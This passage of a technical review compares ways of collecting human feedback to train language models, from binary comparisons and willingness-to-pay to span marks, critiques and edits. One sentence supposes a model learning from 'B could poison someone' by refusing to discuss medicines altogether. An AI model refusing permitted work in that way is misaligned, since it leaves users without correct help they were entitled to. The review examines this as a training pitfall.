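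If the two customers label pairs of responses, their datasets will be identical, because they agree about every pair. An algorithm given identical data must produce the same model for both, so one customer will get the wrong model.

A developer would prefer a third model that gets both right. Training can't always produce one, because it has to keep the model close to its starting point and the model's capacity is limited. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through a run of DPO, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training had traded off some prompts against others without any information about which mattered more.

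They also prove that willingness to pay solves the problem, given enough data. If the hospital would pay $50 to correct the dose and $1 to improve the poem, the algorithm can add up the amounts and choose the careful model. The proof assumes that annotators state the amounts correctly and that each dollar is worth the same to them.

The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible set of preferences, but it doesn't show how often algorithms pick the wrong model in practice. It also assumes that annotators choose without error, so the strength of a preference can't be inferred from how often they pick each response, as it is in the Bradley–Terry model. Finally, a developer who already knows that medical questions matter more can give them more weight in training without asking annotators.

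### Binary answers to broader questions

Another, more basic objection is that the two customers' data are identical because both answered questions about one prompt at a time. If each were asked "Would you rather have the careful model or the charming one?", they would give different answers. That question is still a binary comparison, with one bit per answer, but it compares whole models instead of single responses.

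Economists use binary choices in a similar way to measure how strongly people prefer one thing to another. They offer lotteries, which are options with uncertain results. A pharmacist could choose between these two chatbots:

- one that always recommends 6 mg
- one that recommends 5 mg, but with probability p recommends 50 mg

When p is tiny, the pharmacist should take the gamble, and when p is large, they should refuse it. Suppose they switch at p = 1/1,000. If they maximise expected utility, the two options have equal value at that point:

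u(6 mg) = (1 − p) × u(5 mg) + p × u(50 mg)

which rearranges to

u(5 mg) − u(6 mg) = p × (u(5 mg) − u(50 mg))

The 50 mg error is therefore 1,000 times as bad as the 6 mg error. The pharmacist conveyed this just by choosing between two options, without stating a number.

Lotteries over answers to one prompt would not help the hospital and the card company, though. The two could agree on every gamble about doses and every gamble about poems, and still disagree about how much doses matter relative to poems. The definitions in the proof allow these single-prompt gambles, so the theorem covers them too. To avoid its result, the developer must offer options that span both prompts, for example by asking whether a lovely poem is worth one wrong dose in a thousand.

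Annotators can also compare improvements by answering questions such as "Which matters more, correcting this dose or improving this poem?" Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, these rankings are enough to recover the rewards up to the choice of a zero point and a unit.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* states the point more generally by grouping together all the reward functions that would produce the same data. The data are sufficient for a purpose, such as choosing the best model, if all the reward functions in each group lead to the same result. The hospital's and the card company's reward functions fall into one group, but the two need different models. Whether a feedback format meets this condition depends on which questions the annotator answers, and binary answers can meet it.

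Whitfill and Slocum would probably accept all this. Their proof that willingness to pay works relies on a mathematical equivalence between language models and lotteries, and they suggest that future work could use lottery choices to collect cardinal feedback. So their theorem is a good argument against asking only about pairs of responses to one prompt, but it doesn't show that annotators need to give numbers.

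Asking for a number may still be more practical. Finding the switching point to within one part in a thousand takes about ten choices, because each choice halves the remaining range, while a person can state their willingness to pay in one answer. Whole models are also hard to compare, and Whitfill and Slocum think a person might need weeks to decide between two leading chatbots. Lotteries also require people to reason consistently about small probabilities. The standard theory assumes that people make no errors, and *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) describes attempts to relax that assumption, for instance by adding random noise to the expected utility of each option.

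### What happened when annotators named amounts

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgements of willingness to pay from five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers. The responses they judged came from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The annotators reported that naming an amount made each judgement take roughly 6–10% longer.

Annotators stated what they would pay but didn't actually pay it. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing evidence that hypothetical and real payments usually don't differ much. The dataset also includes answers in which annotators didn't use money, but valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

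Some of the amounts look sensible. One annotator put 6.34 on a full answer about data structures instead of the error message "#NAME?", and a slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family" was valued at 0.13. However, annotators agreed only about 67% of the time on a small shared set.

The researchers then compared ordinary DPO with a version that uses squared error on the stated amounts. On judgements neither model had seen, the cardinal version predicted the amounts with 55.92% lower squared error. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the cardinal version was trained to minimise squared error on such amounts. It could have gained some of its advantage just by learning how large a typical amount is.

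The researchers also tested more directly whether the amounts help select the model an annotator wants. They built two models that differed on only three prompts. Annotators chose between the responses to each prompt, stated amounts, and then said which whole model they preferred. The algorithms could only adjust how much weight to put on each model.

The cardinal method favoured the annotator's preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, against 83.29% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, in which the cardinal method was right 91.67% of the time and DPO 33.33%. The experiment used real human preferences and judged both methods by the annotators' own choice of model, so this part of the study bears most directly on whether cardinal feedback serves an annotator's goals. But it adjusted only one number over three prompts, which is far simpler than training a chatbot. Whitfill and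 Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results, which may have made the method look better than it is. The annotators still expressed their final preference between the two models as a binary comparison.

The largest gains came from simulated preferences. An existing reward model was used in place of a human annotator to provide either the exact difference in reward between two responses or only which one had the higher reward. The chatbot trained on exact differences achieved 50% higher average reward than the other chatbot, and did better after 2,000 training steps than the other did after more than 14,000. The experiment shows that a learning system can make good use of accurate information about how much better one response is, but it did not test whether people can supply that information.

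The researchers repeated this training with the human data:

| Measure | DPO on choices | Cardinal version |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
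| Wins against GPT-4 on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Without weights, both methods did barely better than chance. The cardinal version did better on the pairs with large stated amounts, as expected from its loss, and Claude's importance scores are a partly independent check that those pairs mattered more. The cardinal version did considerably worse on style. Whitfill and Slocum consider that a sensible sacrifice, which it is for a medical chatbot but may not be for the greeting-card company.

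The results also vary a lot with the setting that keeps the model close to its starting point. The unweighted figures were 65.0% for the cardinal version and 50.0% for DPO with a looser setting, but both fell to 34.0% with a tighter one. The cardinal version was ahead on the weighted measures at all three settings, but its advantage ranged from about 2 to 28 percentage points, so the experiments support the direction of the effect much better than its size.

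### When comparing beats scoring

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) argues that people's scores don't necessarily contain as much information as their comparisons, even though you can sort scores to get comparisons. The reason it gives is that people don't compare two things by first scoring each of them.

The researchers gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some workers, chosen at random, estimated numbers, and the others judged which of two items had the larger number. They converted the estimates into comparisons and counted the errors. For distances between American cities, direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time and converted estimates 46%. For spelling mistakes, the rates were closer, at 40% for direct comparisons and 46% for converted estimates. Direct comparison produced fewer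 errors in all seven tasks, and it was also faster.

A comparison still contains only one bit, so lower noise doesn't settle which method gives better final estimates. Shah and colleagues analysed this mathematically. Suppose people make n judgements of d items, spread evenly. If the noise in each score has variance σ², the average squared error of the best estimate from scores is

σ² ÷ (n ÷ d)

or the noise divided by the number of judgements per item. For comparisons, the error has the same form, with the variance of the noise in comparisons in place of σ² and an extra factor that depends on how widely the items differ relative to that noise. The numbers of items and judgements therefore affect both methods in the same way, and only the noise and the spread of the items decide which is better. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reaches the same conclusion. If scoring is the better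 method for a task, collecting ten times as much data won't change that.

The theorem gives only a lower and an upper bound for the extra factor, so it doesn't locate the threshold precisely. If the true values lie between −1 and 1 and the noise in comparisons has a standard deviation of 1, the upper bound is more than 500 million times the lower one. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few questions with known answers.

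With five workers per method, estimates of the true values from comparisons had a much lower squared error than estimates from scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a somewhat lower one for the pitch of sounds (0.444 against 0.508). Scores were slightly better for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358). Both sets of estimates were put on the correct scale before the errors were calculated, which helps comparisons because they contain no information about the scale.

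These results are stronger evidence against ratings than against other cardinal formats, because the workers scored items one at a time, while graded comparisons, sliders and willingness to pay all put two outputs side by side. The questions also had correct numerical answers, so the workers' errors came from misperception, not from uncertainty about what they wanted.

Scores can carry useful information beyond the order in which they rank items, even when people use the scale differently. Wang and Shah (2018) prove this in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, assuming only that each person gives better items higher scores. Many researchers conclude that only the order of each person's scores is worth keeping, because a harsh annotator's 3 may mean the same as a generous annotator's 8.

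Suppose A is better than B. A generous reviewer would give A 0.9 and B 0.8, while a harsh one would give A 0.3 and B 0.1. Each reviewer sees only one item, chosen at random, so neither can rank the two. Someone who ignores the scores can only guess at random which item is better.

If the generous reviewer scores A and the harsh reviewer scores B, A gets 0.9 and B gets 0.1, so A is correctly ahead by 0.8. If they swap, A gets 0.3 and B gets 0.8, so B is wrongly ahead by 0.5. The wrong gap is smaller because both reviewers would score A above B if they saw both. Whenever that is true and one assignment puts B ahead, the other must put A ahead by a larger amount.

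Wang and Shah use this by choosing the higher-scored item with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores. If that probability is (1 + gap ÷ (1 + gap)) ÷ 2, one of the formulas they suggest, the method is right 72% of the time under the first assignment and 33% under the second, or 52.8% on average. Its average always beats a coin toss, though not by much.

This advantage may not carry over to ordinary annotation. Wang and Shah assume that people's scores order items the same way their rankings would, and caution that this may fail when crowdworkers spend very little time on each question. Their motivating cases are careful reviews, such as scientific peer review. In RLHF, the same annotator also usually sees both responses, which removes most of the calibration problem their method addresses.

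How developers combine the answers matters too. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, with answers on an 11-point scale. They then used the answers of a few people in one half of the group to try to predict how the other half had answered. They compared a simple average with a small neural network, and repeated the test after reducing the answers to five points and to two.

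With two-point answers, the network needed about 17 people to match the average of 18. With five-point answers it needed about 10, or 44% fewer than 18, and with the full scale it needed 54% fewer. The network can learn, for instance, that one person is usually harsh, so a mildly negative answer from them suggests that others will be positive. Binary answers contain much less of this information.

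Developers often collect detailed feedback and then discard the detail. Kagrecha and colleagues describe several well-known RLHF projects that reduced annotators' graded comparisons to two or three values for training. They argue that better aggregation would save money, but they haven't trained a chatbot this way. Their method also needs an initial set of questions that many people answer, and in their worked example the cost of that set reduces the saving from 29% to 20%.

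### Pooling several people's judgements

Knowing how much better one response is than another helps to weigh prompts against each other for a single annotator or developer. It also matters when a model has to serve many people who disagree, as with the college applicants and the Pell Grant.

Suppose 40% of users value answer A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 60% value A at 0 and B at 0.2. A's average value is 0.4, more than three times B's 0.12. But if each user follows the choice rule from the previous section with β = 10, B wins about 53% of the comparisons, and a reward model trained on these choices will score B higher.

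Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss. They define distortion as the highest average value any permitted model could provide, divided by the average value the trained model provides, in the worst case over all populations of users. A distortion of 1 would mean nothing is lost. In this example the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.12, or about 3.3.

They prove that if each user contributes one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least about β ÷ 2 for large β. With β = 10, this means that for any method, there is some population for which the model provides only about a fifth of the average value it could have provided. The distortion gets worse as people choose more reliably (as β rises), because they make fewer of the mistakes that reveal how strong their preferences are.

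The training method matters as well as the data. For large β, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad as this limit, and it can grow exponentially with β when the model must stay close to its starting point. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a model to win comparisons against rival models instead of maximising a single reward. Gölz and colleagues prove that it attains the best possible worst case using the same binary choices.

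Slightly richer data can help even when annotators don't say how much better one response is. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), describes results showing that two comparisons from each annotator, instead of one, can be enough to identify which types of people make up a population and in what proportions. This requires some assumptions about the structure of people's preferences, and developers have to record which comparisons came from the same person.

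Asking for amounts addresses the problem directly, but one person's amounts may not be comparable with another's. A rich annotator may offer $50 for an improvement, while a poor annotator who values it more can offer only $5. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, so that everyone's amounts have the same spread. This is reasonable for their purpose, because they treat annotators as judging on behalf of one developer. If the model were meant to serve the annotators themselves, this scaling would give someone with mild preferences as much influence as someone for whom the model's answers matter a great deal.

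## Marking faults and giving reasons

A pharmacist who would pay $50 to replace the 50 mg answer has shown how much the replacement matters, but the developer still has to guess whether the fault was in the dose, the length or the tone. Underlining "50 mg" and writing "ten times too much" identifies the fault, but the developer then has to turn the mark or comment into something that can train a model.

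### A reward for each kind of fault

One way to use marked faults is to train a separate reward model for each kind, as Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) did in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Their annotators read answers to factual questions and marked irrelevant or incoherent text, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. The reward model for relevance scored parts of sentences, the one for facts scored whole sentences, and the one for completeness scored the whole answer.

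An ordinary reward model gives one score at the end of an answer. Here the language model received each score at the end of the passage it applied to:

reward at a word = sum of (weight of the fault type × score of the passage ending at that word)

Another term kept the model close to its starting point. Suppose answer B in the drug-dose case reads "Happy to help! You should take 50 mg." The facts model would give the second sentence a low score and not penalize the first. Unlike training on a binary comparison, this would make the wrong dose less likely and mostly leave the greeting unchanged.

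Marks don't show how much a false statement matters compared with an irrelevant one. Developers choose the weight for each kind of fault, and Wu and colleagues got noticeably different behaviour by changing the weights. A developer may still need the graded answers described in the previous section to learn how much each fault matters.

The model trained on marks did better on all three kinds of error than one trained on comparisons from the same group of annotators. The annotators took about six minutes per question either to mark one answer or to compare four answers with each other.

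A second experiment, on toxic language, shows that some of the benefit can come without any extra information from people. Both versions used the same automatic toxicity detector, but one applied it to the whole text and the other after every sentence. The average toxicity score fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with whole-text rewards and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards worked better because they were placed closer to the toxic language.

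If annotators write comments without marking anything, a model can try to find the passages they mean. *Text2Grad* (2025) matches each phrase of a critique to a passage of the answer and converts the match into a reward for that passage. But "B could poison someone" then becomes a low reward for "50 mg", and the reason is lost again. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to span-level rewards in general.

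### Training on the words themselves

A developer can also have a language model act on a written comment and then train it on the result. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, asked annotators to describe the most important shortcoming of a model's summary. A language model wrote five new summaries in response to each comment and picked the one that seemed to follow it best. The researchers then fine-tuned a model to imitate the chosen summaries, without showing it the comments.

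This works only if the model can follow the comment. When the researchers asked GPT-3 models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time and the next largest 8.2%. Still, fine-tuning on the rewritten summaries worked at least as well as fine-tuning on human-written summaries. Using a reward model trained on comparisons to choose among the fine-tuned model's summaries worked better than either kind of feedback alone.

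In the same study, human judges preferred the rewrite that the model had picked to a random one 56% of the time, but they preferred the longest rewrite to a random one 65% of the time. Judges can prefer a rewrite for reasons that have little to do with the comment, such as its length, and this caveat also applies to the results that follow.

Song and colleagues add reinforcement learning to the rewriting step. The model answers a question, reads a critique and answers again. Training then makes the second answer more likely as a reply to the original question, to the extent that its reward exceeds the first attempts' average. In a second method, the model also learns to predict the critique.

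An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with ordinary rewards solved 37% of a set of logic puzzles about who is lying. The first method raised this to 80% and the second to 88%. The gains on a set of competition mathematics problems were much smaller, from 52.6% to 54.8% with the first method and 56.7% with the second. When the researchers replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, the first method did considerably worse, so the content of the critiques mattered.

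Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need neither a reward nor a rewrite. They use whatever the user writes next. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to "Is water wet?", the model replies "YES, water is wet.", and the user complains that they asked for yes or no only. The researchers show the model this complaint alongside the original question, and calculate how likely each word of its answer would have been if it had known:

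signal for a word = ln(probability with the complaint ÷ probability without it)

Suppose the model gave "water" a probability of 0.6 originally and 0.03 when the complaint was added to its context. The signal is ln(0.03/0.6), or about −3, so training makes "water" less likely at that point. "YES" gets no such penalty. If the user changes the subject instead of complaining, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing.

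The researchers trained four models on about 14,000 real conversations, chosen because they contained signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. When trained on unselected conversations, Qwen3-8B gained less and got slightly worse at mathematics and coding.

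*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) takes a related approach. It trains a model to produce responses that fit a given piece of feedback, much as an image generator produces pictures that fit a caption.

### From marked spans to preference pairs

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, combine marks, reasons and rewriting, and compare the result with ordinary binary comparisons. Their tasks call for long answers based on a document, for example designing a staff training programme from a restaurant review. The procedure has four steps:

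1. Llama-3.1-8B writes two answers to a question.
2. An annotator highlights passages they like or dislike in each answer and ticks reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy". They can add a reason of their own. Then they choose the better answer.
3. Llama rewrites the answer to fix the first disliked passage, then rewrites that version to fix the second, and so on from left to right. It sees all of the annotator's marks and reasons.
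4. Each version becomes the preferred half of a pair, with the version before it as the other half.

The list of 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one came from a pilot study in which three annotators explained their marks in their own words. Four other annotators then produced the main dataset of 277 marked answers. They highlighted 1,303 disliked passages but only 145 liked ones, so the training pairs consist of 1,303 edits that each try to fix a fault.

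Marking added little time, presumably because annotators had to read and think about two long answers either way. The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 for the comparison alone.

The researchers trained Llama on different sets of pairs, then had four people make 263 comparisons of the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts. The researchers converted these comparisons into Elo ratings, which are used in chess and are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale. A GPT-4 judge made another 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts.

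| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Difference from the best model (95% interval) | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Fine-tuning on final rewrites only | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| First edit of each answer | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Original against final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
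| Single edits, downsampled | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| All single edits | 1,303 | 1634 | – | 1629 |

Human judges put the model trained on all the edits 169 points ahead of the one trained on comparisons, which means they would prefer its answer about 73% of the time. The interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or from a 51% to an 81% preference, so their votes are also compatible with almost no advantage. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead is 253 points, and the interval runs from 207 to 291.

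CH-Wang and colleagues also calculate that their procedure yields 10.4 training pairs in the time that comparison yields about one, more than nine times the rate. They caution against simply counting pairs, and their results support this, since the model trained on 277 edits did almost as well as the one trained on all 1,303.

Making the pairs so similar also meant that training on single edits with DPO could break down completely. DPO trains a model to widen the gap in likelihood between the two texts in a pair, and when the texts share nearly all their words, the gap can widen even as both become less likely. The researchers tried four training methods on every dataset and kept whichever did best on separate validation data. This was DPO for the ordinary comparisons and a method designed for closely matched pairs for everything else.

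### Whether the annotators disagreed

All four annotators judged the same 100 items, so the researchers could measure their agreement using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.47 for the choice between answers, but agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible.

The variation in what annotators marked looks like a serious problem, because it suggests that a different annotator would have produced quite different training data. CH-Wang and colleagues instead treat it as information about the breadth of people's preferences, and think the model should learn from all of it. Nobody had asked the annotators to mark every fault, so someone who left a passage unmarked might still agree that it was bad.

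This is surely right in part, since one annotator may highlight "50 mg" and another the whole sentence, and a measure of exact agreement counts these as different. In 300 examples that two annotators each marked, Wu and colleagues also found that the annotators seldom agreed on exact boundaries but agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained false statements. The annotators also agreed more on each type of error than they did when comparing answers. However, they had three defined kinds of error to look for and reference passages to check the facts against, whereas CH-Wang's annotators had 39 reasons and were judging what they personally liked.

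The kinder reading, that annotators recognize the same faults but each mark only some of them, can also be tested. Suppose an answer has 30 sentences, 10 of them faulty, and every annotator would acknowledge those 10 faults if asked. Each annotator marks five of the 10 at random. On average, two annotators would have only 2.5 marked sentences in common, but kappa over all 30 sentences would be 0.4, because neither marks any of the 20 good ones. If agreement by sentence were still negligible, incomplete marking of a small set of shared faults could not explain it. Either most of the answer was faulty, or the annotators had different ideas of what a fault was.

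A more direct test would be to show annotators each other's marks and ask whether they agree. Looking for passages that one annotator liked and another disliked would not help much, because annotators marked only one liked passage for every two answers and could disagree a good deal without marking the same passages.

People preferred the trained model's answers even though each rewrite had followed one annotator's marks. This is some indirect evidence that the marks were not mostly personal quirks, but only if the marks are what improved the model.

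### What caused the gain

The rewrites contain information about what an annotator disliked, but they may also simply be better answers. An ordinary comparison includes only answers the model has already written. Asking any writer for a second draft can improve the text, even without comments.

The fine-tuning-only condition rules out the simplest version of this explanation. Training Llama to imitate the final rewrites gave a rating of 1377, no better than the 1383 it started with. The rewrites had no visible effect until training contrasted them with worse examples. But their quality may still have mattered once they became the preferred half of a pair.

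The larger number of edits does not explain their advantage, because they still scored 1620 when downsampled to 277 pairs, the same number as the ordinary comparisons. The 277 first edits scored lower, at 1525. Variety in which faults are fixed may matter, since Llama worked from left to right and the first edits therefore all fix the earliest marked fault in an answer. The human ratings are too uncertain to establish a difference between the two sets of edits, although it was clear when GPT-4 was the judge.

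The form of the pairs could also make training more efficient, whether a person or Llama found the fault. Two independently written answers differ in many ways, whereas an edited answer differs from the previous version mainly in one passage.

None of the conditions separates these possibilities from the effect of the annotators' knowledge, because every rewrite used human marks. The study lacks a control set of rewrites for which Llama found the faults itself or received the marks without the reasons. If a model trained on those rewrites did equally well, the annotators' opinions would have contributed little. CH-Wang and colleagues list both ideas as future work.

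Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) ran a control of this kind in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, using real conversations in which users had complained. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the conversations, answer each request twice, once with access to the user's complaint and once with only the request. They then fine-tuned two smaller models on each set of answers, using conversations from two sources.

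On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, training on the answers that used the complaint gave better scores in three of the four cases, by 0.15 to 0.55 points out of ten, and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, whose requests are longer and more detailed, it gave worse scores in all four cases, by 4 to 20 points. Nearly all the improvement over the original models came from training on the stronger model's answers, whether or not they used the complaint.

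Perhaps the benchmarks understated the value of the complaints, since a user who asked for more detail might have liked an answer that a benchmark judge would find too long. The researchers partly checked this by giving a reward model the complaint as well as the request. On one of the two sources, it scored the answer that used the complaint higher only 48% of the time, compared with 19% when it was given the request alone. But nobody asked the users themselves. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints may teach a model to look for unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when the request is already clear.

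The critiques in the experiments of Song and colleagues came from a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the Llama model had. A critique of a logic puzzle can pass on the larger model's skill at logic. Everyone already agrees that the goal is the correct solution, so the large gains on puzzles are evidence about how well critiques teach, but very little evidence about how well they communicate what a person wants.

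Studies that don't also supply improved answers give better evidence that words help. In Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiment, the marks were used to train reward models, and the language model learned from those models' scores of its own outputs. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested written reasons in a similar way. An expert read short stories by a smaller model and gave each story a detailed written assessment and a score. The researchers trained one reward model on the full assessments and another on the scores alone, with the same amount of data.

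The researchers then trained the story-writing model on each reward model in turn, collecting new assessments as they went. With the reward model trained only on scores, the expert judged the stories to be getting worse within 200 training steps of every update, even as the reward model rated them more highly. The reward model trained on the full assessments was much more robust, and using it improved the stories as much as training directly on the expert's own scores. In a smaller version of the experiment, the assessments worked as well without the scores as with them.

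In this comparison, the reasons provided a benefit that the numbers couldn't. But the reward model trained on assessments also learned to write an assessment before giving a score, so some of its robustness may come from reasoning at greater length. The expert was Claude Opus 4.1, which could produce 20,000 detailed assessments before training began and 10,000 more for each update. The experiment shows that a learning system can use large numbers of good reasons, but people may not give reasons that are as complete or as closely connected to their scores.

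### Conditions and exceptions

Marks and comments on particular answers leave the developer to work out the general rule, but people can also state the rule themselves. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when a survey asked them how an AI system should behave. The replies averaged 40 words.

Many respondents attached conditions. One wanted a system that "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Others wanted it to behave differently in professional settings than in storytelling, or differently with children. Some gave rules without exceptions, for example that the system must never recommend anything illegal. The replies show that people can express such conditions in a sentence, but not how often they would do so unprompted, because the survey had invited them to mention different contexts.

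To do the same with binary comparisons, an annotator needs a separate comparison for each situation. If the annotator wants different behaviour for children, in professional settings, and when a user has asked for bluntness, those three conditions already combine into eight situations.

The respondents also disagreed with each other. Of the 229 who commented on whether a system should seem human, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't and the rest had mixed feelings. The most common wish, truthfulness, appeared in 49% of the replies, and no other wish appeared in more than 23%.

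Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale then checked the facts in 50 conversations from the same project, in which people had chatted with language models and picked the responses they preferred. Twelve of the responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. The researchers suggest that choices like these could unintentionally make a model less truthful.

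Two cases can't show how common this is, and the users may well have wanted the truth but missed the errors. If so, these were what Xing calls comparisons that are hard because the difference is hidden. Span feedback would not have helped such users, since people can't underline a mistake they haven't seen, but a general statement might have. Someone who writes "check every dose against a reliable source" has expressed a goal that covers the 50 mg answer, even if they would have chosen that answer in a comparison. The developer then needs another way to check doses, but knows that the person wants them checked.

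The study did not train any system on the survey responses, so it can't show that a model would follow wishes stated this way, or that the people who wrote them would like the result.

### How a comment can be misread

Somebody also has to interpret people's words. Some people who asked for truthfulness wanted sources that experts agree on, others wanted every side of an argument, and others wanted unpopular facts or ones they thought were being censored. A system that always gave the expert consensus would satisfy the first group and annoy the last. In one of the 50 conversations, a user dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccine safety as propaganda.

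Two people independently recorded which values appeared in a tenth of the survey replies and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49. Each was consistent, but they understood some categories differently, such as helpfulness and customisation. A language model agreed with the human reader about as well, with a kappa of 0.55.

Grounding is also difficult because it is often unclear how broadly a comment should apply. In the drug-dose case, a model could respond to "B could poison someone" by correcting the dose, adding a warning, or refusing to discuss medicines from then on. Refusing would prevent the chatbot from poisoning anyone, but the annotator wanted a chatbot that gives people the right dose.

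Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a user who asks for a more formal version of an email. Their method then makes words such as "Hey" and "Quick" less likely in later work emails. This helps if the user disliked the first version, but the model has learned something false if they wanted a casual email for a colleague and a formal one for their manager. The researchers also found that the method sometimes treated a change of subject as mild approval of the previous answer, although the user may have given up.

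Models can fail to recognise feedback. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in complete conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained any, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models presumably do better. But even a model that understood feedback perfectly could learn the opposite of what its developer wanted, because some of the clearest praise the researchers found came from users who had tricked a model into helping with something harmful.

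An annotator could catch many of these mistakes by looking at what the model did with their comment. CH-Wang and colleagues had software check that each rewrite changed only one part of the answer, but they acknowledge that some intermediate versions may be worse than the ones before. A binary comparison, in which the annotator sees the text before and after the edit and picks the better version, would reveal whether the model had understood the comment.

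## Corrections, edits and demonstrations

When a language model rewrites an answer to follow an annotator's comment, the rewrite may not match what the annotator meant. Annotators can avoid this risk by writing the improvement themselves, either as a correction (also called an edit) to the system's output or as a demonstration of their own.

Annotators who give corrections, edits or demonstrations supply their own output, so they aren't limited to the system's attempts. But they have to be able to produce a good answer, while annotators who compare or rate outputs only need to recognise one.

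### What the system infers

A system that uses Jeon and colleagues' choice rule treats a single demonstration as evidence that it is better than anything else the annotator could have produced.

A system can interpret a correction in two ways. The cautious interpretation is that the corrected answer is better than the original, which makes the correction a binary comparison in which the annotator wrote one of the answers. The bolder interpretation is that the annotator chose the best of all the corrections they could have made. Under this interpretation, if a pharmacist changes only the dose in answer B, the system would infer that the friendly opening is fine and that the answer needs no warning, since the pharmacist could have cut the opening or added a warning. This inference is useful if the pharmacist considered those changes, but wrong if they were in a hurry and didn't.

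A demonstration doesn't include the other answers the annotator could have written, so the developer has to assume them. Suppose an annotator demonstrates a correct but curt answer about the dose. The developer considers two explanations equally likely: the annotator prefers curt answers by a reward difference of 3, or prefers friendly ones by the same amount. If the annotator's reliability β is 1 and they could write either kind, they would write the curt one 95% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second. A developer who assumes this would be 95% sure after one demonstration that the annotator prefers curt answers.

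Suppose the annotator is writing in their third language and can only manage a curt answer. They would have written it whatever they preferred, so the demonstration contains no information about which tone they prefer. The developer is still 95% sure that they prefer curt answers, and more than 99.9% sure after three such demonstrations. Lowering β doesn't really fix this, because it models random mistakes, while a lack of skill pushes every demonstration in the same direction.

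### When the editor knows more than the model

The assumed options can also be wrong because the annotator could write things that the system had no basis for writing. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) analysed clinicians' edits to notes that an AI product had drafted for 30,000 medical visits in the United States. It estimates that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the model's input did not support.

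Many of these edits were probably correct, since the clinician may have seen a new lab result or spoken to a colleague. But if a developer trains a model to reproduce the edited note from the original input, the model learns to state lab results that aren't in the input.

Real edits of this kind aren't public, so Jeong and colleagues tested the effect with simulated ones. They had GPT-5.5 revise drafts of hospital summaries to match the summaries clinicians had written, then fine-tuned three small models on the revised drafts. The models covered more of what clinicians had included, but their accuracy scores all fell, with the largest drop from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale from 1 to 5.

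The researchers then undid the unsupported edits before training, which kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners checked the summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they found the untrained model's summary better supported than the summary from the model trained on raw edits. When the model was trained on the filtered edits instead, its summary was at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine cases.

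Separating general improvements from personal taste was harder. The software that sorted the edits agreed with experts on this distinction in only 13 of 25 cases, and the experts were unanimous in only 16. A clinician who edits a note wants a correct record for one patient and may have no view about how the system should write notes for other patients.

### Apple's study of designers

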